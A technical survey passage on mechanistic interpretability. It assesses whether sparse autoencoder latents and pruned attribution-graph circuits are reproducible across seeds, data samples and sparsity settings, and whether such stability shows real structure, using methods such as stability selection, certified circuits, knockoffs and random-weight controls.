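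Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.9 give similar results, and Shah and Samworth find that $q$ matters little if the analyst adjusts the cutoff to match. Melikechi and Miller cite several later studies that found the method sensitive to these choices. The main advantage of stability selection is that an analyst can start from an acceptable number of errors, which is easier to justify than a value of $\lambda$, and the integrated version needs only that number.

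### Voting across pruning thresholds

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, applies the same kind of counting to attribution graphs, but varies the pruning thresholds instead of the data. The method builds one graph for a prompt and prunes it with $B$ different pairs of node and edge thresholds. Each edge $e$ gets the score

$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of pruned circuits that contain } e}{B}.$$

The consensus circuit contains the edges with a score of 1. Parekh calls edges "contingent" if they score at least 0.5 but less than 1, and treats those below 0.5 as noise.

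The thresholds need to be chosen carefully. If three settings give circuits of 50, 100 and 200 edges, each contained in the next, the only edges in all three are those of the 50-edge circuit, so the vote returns the strictest setting's circuit. This happened with three nested settings on all 50 prompts that Parekh tested on Gemma 2 2B. Parekh therefore also used crossed settings, which combine a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, or the reverse.

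Crossing the thresholds may not fully avoid the problem. If each edge had a fixed score, the consensus would equal the circuit that combines the strictest node threshold with the strictest edge threshold. In practice, the edge threshold applies to the influence that remains after node pruning, so the two circuits can differ. Comparing them would show how much the vote adds beyond using the strictest thresholds.

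With nine crossed settings, the circuits for a prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.33, and the consensus matched one of the nine on only 8 of 50 prompts. Parekh then tested the consensus nodes on 20 prompts by patching. The test copies the nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measures how far the output moves towards that answer.

| Nodes patched | Average recovery |
|---|---|
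| All nodes kept by any setting | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Same number of random nodes | 6.8 |
| Same number of nodes with similar influence | 1.6 |

The consensus nodes clearly matter to the output. Oddly, nodes with similar influence did worse than random ones, which makes that control hard to interpret. The test also didn't include an ordinary circuit from a single setting, so it doesn't show that voting helped.

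When Parekh compared circuits of equal size, the best single setting for each prompt beat the consensus on 44 of 50 prompts, although the consensus retained almost as much of the graph's total influence. Parekh points out that a researcher wouldn't know in advance which setting was best. Voting avoids that choice and takes little extra time, since nine prunings added only about 5% to the time needed to build the graph.

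The method doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. The researcher chooses a fixed list of nine settings, so the reasoning behind Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound doesn't apply, and adding more loose settings would raise the scores of weak edges. All nine circuits also come from the same transcoder and the same prompt. If the transcoder skips a step in the computation, the same misleading edge can appear in every circuit and score 1.

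### Circuits that survive changes to the prompts

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) vary the data and provide a guarantee. Their method takes any circuit-discovery algorithm and a set of examples, such as prompts for one task. It deletes each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of runs include it, and out if more than that share exclude it. Otherwise, the method abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

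With the default deletion rate of 0.6 and a $\tau$ of 0.95, the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. If a researcher replaces one prompt, the deletion step removes it in 60% of runs anyway, and those runs stay the same. The new prompt can affect only the other 40%. A component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will therefore still appear in more than 55%. The same reasoning gives the number of edits that can't overturn a majority:

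$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

Anani and colleagues state that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision about each certified component stays the same within this radius. The formula seems to support the slightly weaker claim that the component keeps its majority. Its share could still fall from 95% to 55%, and the method would then abstain.

On GPT-2 Small, certified circuits for IOI were as accurate as EAP-IG circuits but used 12.9% of the model's edges instead of 30%. For Greater-Than, they needed 1% instead of 4%. Anani and colleagues chose the deletion rate and $\tau$ separately for each language task and reported the best combination, which favours their method. In an image classifier, where they used the default settings, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels, while the uncertified method reached 83% with 70%.

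Every run within a certification uses the same circuit size, so the guarantee doesn't cover a change of sparsity. Two researchers who choose different sizes could both get certified circuits and still disagree about the edges. Stability under a few edits also doesn't guarantee that a circuit applies to the task in general. If all the prompts share one template, a circuit that works only for that template could easily be certified.

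### Fake latents as a control

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used knockoffs, artificial variables that serve as a control group, to find which latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M help predict whether a film review is positive. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents and generated a knockoff for each. The knockoffs imitate the latents' correlations but contain no extra information about the label.

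An L1-penalized classifier then assigns weights to all 1,024 variables. Each latent's score $W_j$ is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is equally likely to beat its copy or lose to it. The number of latents that lose by at least $t$ therefore estimates how many of those that win by at least $t$ are false. To keep the expected share of false selections at or below 10%, the method picks the smallest $t$ for which

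$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1.$$

It selected 129 latents, which means that at most 11 lost to their copies by the same margin.

Knockoffs handle decoys better than resampling does. A decoy's copy has the same correlations with the relevant variables, so the classifier is as likely to choose the copy as the decoy. But the guarantee depends on how closely the copies resemble the real latents. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution, even though many latents are exactly zero on most inputs.

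Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents carry no signal about sentiment, but the method limits only false selections, so it may miss latents that do carry signal. A latent can also fail the test because another latent carries the same information. The experiment used one SAE and one penalty, so it doesn't show whether the 129 latents would still be selected with a different SAE or penalty.

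### Dictionaries built from recurring latents

Gerasimov and colleagues used recurrence across seeds to build new SAEs. They pooled the latents from several SAEs trained with different seeds, removed near-duplicates using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, and estimated how often each remaining latent reappears in other runs. They then initialized new SAEs with the 16,384 most recurrent latents, the 16,384 least recurrent, or a random selection from the pool, and trained them briefly.

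The SAEs built from the most recurrent latents explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, while those built from the least recurrent explained much less. A modest number of source SAEs supplied enough stable latents to fill most of the dictionary. These results suggest that researchers can report only recurring structure and lose little accuracy. However, further training made some latents less recurrent, so the less stable directions may still help with reconstruction.

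The procedure has no error guarantee. Its source SAEs differed only in seed and all had 64 active latents, so a mixture of features that every run learns at that sparsity level would count as highly recurrent. A simple extension would be to pool SAEs with different numbers of active latents.

### A proposed protocol

Researchers could combine these methods to vary the data, the seed and the sparsity setting together. The protocol proposed below uses parts of these methods and is untested as a whole.

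Researchers should choose the sparsity settings, the matching rule and the cutoff for reporting a latent before training. For a TopK SAE, the settings might be 32, 64 and 128 active latents. A match should require both similar activations and a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, because a blend of two features can pass the cosine test.

Some text should be kept for scoring, because Sankaran warns that learned features look more important than they are when judged on the data used to learn them. This part can be small, since in Sankaran's simulations learning the features needed more data than selecting among them. Splitting the remaining text in half twice, at random, gives four halves. Training an SAE for each combination of three sparsity settings, three seeds and four halves takes 36 SAEs, fewer than the 96 that Gerasimov and colleagues trained for their main experiment. Each SAE should be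 trained on the same number of tokens, because Lim and colleagues found that stability across seeds generally rises with training at 64 and 128 active latents.

**Count recurrences at each setting.** Pool the latents from all the SAEs and remove duplicates to get one list of candidates. For each candidate, record the share of runs with a match at each sparsity setting, leaving out the run it came from. A single average would hide the difference between these two invented latents:

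| Latent | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 90% | 20% | 70% |
| Q | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

P depends on sparsity and may be a mixture or a broad latent that later splits. Q depends on the seed or the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's rule with a cutoff of 90% would keep only P, while a rule that requires a selection frequency of at least 60% at every setting would keep only Q. Publishing all three frequencies lets readers apply either rule.

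The bound on false selections doesn't apply to SAE latents, because each SAE learns its own latents and there is no fixed list of $p$ candidates. An alternative is to use a null model by repeating the whole procedure on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing from text. If 6,000 latents pass the cutoff in the real model and 300 pass in the random one, the procedure might account for about 5% of the recurring latents. For claims that latents predict a label, the equivalent control is to shuffle the labels.

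To adapt the grid for circuits, the researcher would vary the prompts and the pruning thresholds, along with the transcoder's sparsity and seed if the nodes are latents. Requiring an edge to appear in every run could discard edges that the circuit needs, as in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task. The researcher should therefore measure the circuit's faithfulness at several cutoffs, using prompts that were not used to select its edges.

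## Whether persistence shows that structure is real

A latent that appears across seeds, data samples and sparsity settings is reproducible. Most researchers also want to conclude that the language model itself uses whatever the latent represents, but training can produce the same spurious latent every time. A latent that doesn't recur may still reflect real structure, because different runs can represent the same structure with different latents.

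### Errors that every run repeats

Runs with different seeds start in different places but minimize the same loss on the same data. Repeating a run therefore exposes errors that depend on the starting point, but not errors that lower the loss. The lasso decoy enters the model at every penalty below 1.2, and lasso would select it again on a second sample from the same source. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, for neural representations in general, the training procedure and the objective determine what independently trained models reliably agree on.

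Mixtures of features at low L0 are an error of this kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their theorem that training moves away from the correct dictionary "regardless of initialization" when L0 is too low. In the earlier two-feature example, the best SAE with one active latent has one correct latent and one tilted by 31.7 degrees. Either latent can be the tilted one, so two solutions are equally good. If two runs reach different solutions, each latent has a cosine of 0.85 with its partner in the other run. This is above the usual cut-off of 0.7, so a researcher would report perfect stability even though each run contains a mixture.

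Absorption may recur for a similar reason. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that hierarchical concepts naturally lead to absorbed solutions that are partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss. Changing the penalty may not prevent absorption, since even a very weak penalty on the number of active latents favours it.

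A shared random start can also make latents look persistent. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared the latents of TopK transcoders with their random starting directions. Among latents that didn't correspond to any single neuron, the encoder directions had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, and many were above 0.8. Two dictionaries trained with different penalties could start from the same random directions, and a latent could keep a cosine of 0.85 with its starting direction in both. Even if training moved the two versions in unrelated directions, their cosine would be about 0.72, and they would count as a match.

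A training procedure can also fail consistently across penalties. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained L1 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. One set of runs used data with about six active features per input and varied the penalty over a hundredfold range. These SAEs reconstructed the inputs almost perfectly, but with 75 to 122 active latents. The latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.47 to 0.73 with it, depending on the penalty. None of the 200 SAEs in the main experiment recovered all the features. Neither did any of 3,300 others trained with a more common optimizer, although a third of those had too few latents to do so.

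The 20 runs at each setting ended with losses that agreed to three decimal places, and doubling the training time at one setting changed almost nothing. But these are summary measures, and because the SAEs used more active latents than there are dimensions, runs with the same loss could easily have different latents. The experiment is good evidence that consistent training results don't imply recovery, but it doesn't show that the same wrong latents recur. It also used only one set of feature directions and the oldest SAE design.

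### Stability and probing favour different sparsity levels

The stable share of latents in a TopK SAE falls as $k$ rises, so a researcher who chose $k$ by stability alone would usually pick a low value. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that probing worked best at a much higher L0, about 200, while many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If they are right that SAEs with a low L0 mix features, the most stable settings may be ones that reliably learn mixtures.

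The two results come from different SAEs, so they may not conflict. The main stability figures are for TopK SAEs with 8,192 or 16,384 latents, on models with 512 or 768 dimensions. The probing results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, on models with 2,048 or 2,304 dimensions. An L0 of 200 is 9% to 10% of the dimensions in those larger models. The same share would be about 70 active latents on GPT-2 Small and fewer than 50 on Pythia-70M. There is no strong reason to expect L0 to scale this way. If it did, the GPT-2 stability experiments would already include the right $k$, and stability there would be only about ten percentage points lower than at a $k$ of 32.

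On Pythia-70M, Jedryszek and Crook measured $c_{\text{dec}}$, the average overlap between decoder directions, which should be lowest at the correct L0. The overlap fell from 0.043 at $k = 40$ to 0.035 at $k = 320$. Lim and colleagues found that stability on the same layer collapsed between $k = 128$ and $k = 256$, so the two measures point to opposite ends of the range. But random directions in 512 dimensions also have an average overlap of 0.035, so the low overlap at $k = 320$ might mean only that many latents had learned very little.

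Jedryszek and Crook also tested probing and agreement between seeds on TopK SAEs at four values of $k$. Without their weight penalty, fewer than 2% of latents passed the strict matching rule at any $k$, which is too few to compare stability across values of $k$. The conflict may also be specific to some SAE designs, since the stability of JumpReLU SAEs hardly changed with L0. For TopK, stability is probably more useful for comparing latents within one SAE than for choosing $k$.

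### Real structure that looks unstable

Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability to runs choosing different axes for the same subspace, as mentioned earlier. To see how large that subspace is, they measured the effective rank of a set of decoder directions,

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that has those directions as its columns. A set spread evenly over $m$ perpendicular directions has an effective rank of $m$, and an uneven spread gives a lower value. For sets of equal size, the effective rank was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 80% to 81% for stable ones.

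The main directions among one run's unstable latents described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as its own. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents by their decoder directions worked about equally well on the run it was trained on and on others.

Subspaces this large inevitably overlap to some extent. A random subspace of 450 dimensions contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of any vector in a 768-dimensional space. The close agreement between runs is better evidence than overlap alone, but it may partly reflect the directions in which GPT-2's activations vary most. Repeating the analysis on a network with random weights would help to separate this effect from real structure.

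Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that real features can be unstable. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs found the 80 features outside the plane in almost every run, but the latents for the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. A researcher who reported only stable latents would have left out those 20 features, even though they were real by construction.

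Rotation within the plane probably isn't the whole explanation. Two random directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 about a quarter of the time, so if another run had ten latents at random angles in that plane, at least one would match about 95% of the time. The SAEs therefore probably used very few latents for the plane, or latents that also pointed partly outside it. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results show one way instability can arise, but don't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

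In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, so insufficient training is not the main cause of the instability.

Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents recur most, which seems to conflict with the subspace explanation. They considered whether a crowded latent might simply match any nearby direction in the other SAE. However, the activations of matched latents had a correlation of 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of latents and 0.87 in the most isolated tenth, which is evidence against this. The finding and the explanation could still both be right, since they checked latents that had a match, while the subspace explanation is mainly about latents that didn't.

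Two SAEs can also perform similarly with largely different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, and its single latents detected concepts about as well. But only 2% of its latents strictly matched the reference, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. Two runs on the full data might not match much better, since Paulo and Belrose found that fewer than half of latents matched between seeds on other models.

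Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on more and more data will converge on the same latents if four conditions hold. The runs must share an objective, the data must represent that objective accurately, training must reach the optimum, and every optimal SAE must have the same latents, apart from their order. The clock-face example violates the last condition because rotating the four latents leaves the loss unchanged. When all four conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the runs will agree, so if the optimal dictionary contains mixtures, every run will converge on them.

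### Networks with random weights

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2 with the same settings as their main experiment. Over a wide range of matching cut-offs, the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable latents dominated. Yet many of the latents had automatic descriptions that predicted well when they would fire.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) had already shown the problem with descriptions in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the latent fired. Scores on this test overlapped between trained and random weights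 for the largest model, and were further apart for the smallest.

The test can detect meaningless latents. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. A network with random weights still processes the same word consistently, so its latents can respond to particular words and be easy to describe. To distinguish trained networks from random ones, they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. This number grew in later layers of trained models, while most latents in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer.

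The collapse in stability is good evidence that stable latents depend on something the network learned, not on SAE training alone. It doesn't show that each stable latent is a correct feature, because correlations between learned features can also make mixtures of them stable. The control tested only one sparsity level, 64 active latents, so it doesn't show whether stability would separate the two networks equally well at other levels.

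### Evidence that doesn't depend on the penalty

The best independent evidence comes from tests whose standard of success doesn't change with the penalty. A researcher can change a latent's activation and observe the model's behaviour, or compare latents with features planted in artificial data or with the model's neurons.

A latent's effect on the model is more relevant than its recurrence, but it has to be compared with a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On the earlier test of changing Paris's country without changing its language, these restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

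That baseline is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves a learned component with a length of 0.6, much larger than the typical overlap of about 0.02 between random directions in this model. SAEs with fixed random decoders are a cleaner baseline. They scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs at the same sparsity levels. Training the decoder therefore helps, but SAEs get most of the score without it, perhaps because the test involves learning which of the 73,728 latents to change.

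Evidence that stable latents are better for steering is also weak. Jedryszek and Crook found that their weight penalty raised the share of working latents that strictly matched across seeds from under 2% to about 35%, and raised steering success from 6.3% to 13.0%. But the 13.0% figure excludes 115 of the 300 sampled latents, which had no valid description. If we count those as failures, success is 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could easily be chance. Any real improvement might come from the much smaller dictionary that the penalty leaves, rather than from stability.

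With artificial data, researchers can check each latent against the truth. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and set L0 to the true value of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features. Setting L0 correctly was therefore not enough to recover the planted features. On GPT-2, TopK and BatchTopK were almost equally stable, so a stability score might not reveal such a difference.

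A transcoder is trained to approximate an MLP block, whose neurons are the same whatever sparsity penalty the transcoder uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, all with 64 active latents. They then looked for latents whose encoder and decoder directions both closely match those of a single neuron. Their counts give both the share of latents recurring across seeds that match a neuron and the share of neuron-matching latents that recur.

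| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring latents | Share of recurring latents that match a neuron | Share of neuron-matching latents that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% |

Latents that correspond to a real component nearly always recur, so failure to recur is strong evidence that a latent doesn't match a single neuron. Recurrence is weaker evidence that a latent does match one, especially in wide transcoders.

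The latents that match neurons also seem to account for most of the transcoder's resemblance to the original MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how each output responds to a small change in each input. The similarity was about 0.3 both for all latents together and for the neuron-matching ones alone, but 0.05 for the rest. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Removing the contributions of the latents that match those neurons cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

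In attribution graphs for Gemma 3 4B, neuron-matching latents made up 56% to 61% of the nodes in the last third of the layers, whether the graph was pruned to 10 or 100 latents per token. They were less common in early layers, where stricter pruning reduced their share further.

A latent can be real without matching a neuron, because a model may spread a concept over several neurons. Transcoder latents fired on the right two-word phrase for about 76% of the phrases tested, while single neurons did so for almost none. A match shows only that the latent corresponds to a component, and that component may respond to several concepts. A match also counts as evidence only if the encoder started from random values. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions, the share of latents whose encoder resembled a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%.

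### Experiments that would settle the question

The most direct test would measure persistence and correctness on the same latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) already has most of what this test needs. It uses 35 SAEs trained on the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, with five designs at seven L0s from 15 to 45 (the true L0 is 34). It also includes three deliberately degraded SAEs and a perfect one built from the true features, which can be used to check whether a scoring method works.

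Researchers could train SAEs with several seeds at each L0, group the latents by how often they recur across seeds and across L0s, and count how many in each group match a true feature. The match should be strict, with a cosine of perhaps 0.95, because mixtures can pass a threshold of 0.7. If latents that recur at many L0s are correct much more often than those that recur only across seeds, persistence across penalties is useful extra evidence. If many of the most stable latents at an L0 of 15 are mixtures, choosing sparsity by stability is a mistake. The test should include wider SAEs, since SAEs this narrow mix some features at any L0.

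Researchers could measure both stability and probing performance on the same language-model SAEs, at L0 values from about 20 to 400 with several seeds at each. They could also repeat Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison at several values of $k$. If lowering $k$ makes more latents recur but a smaller share of those match neurons, the extra stability probably comes from artefacts of the sparsity limit.
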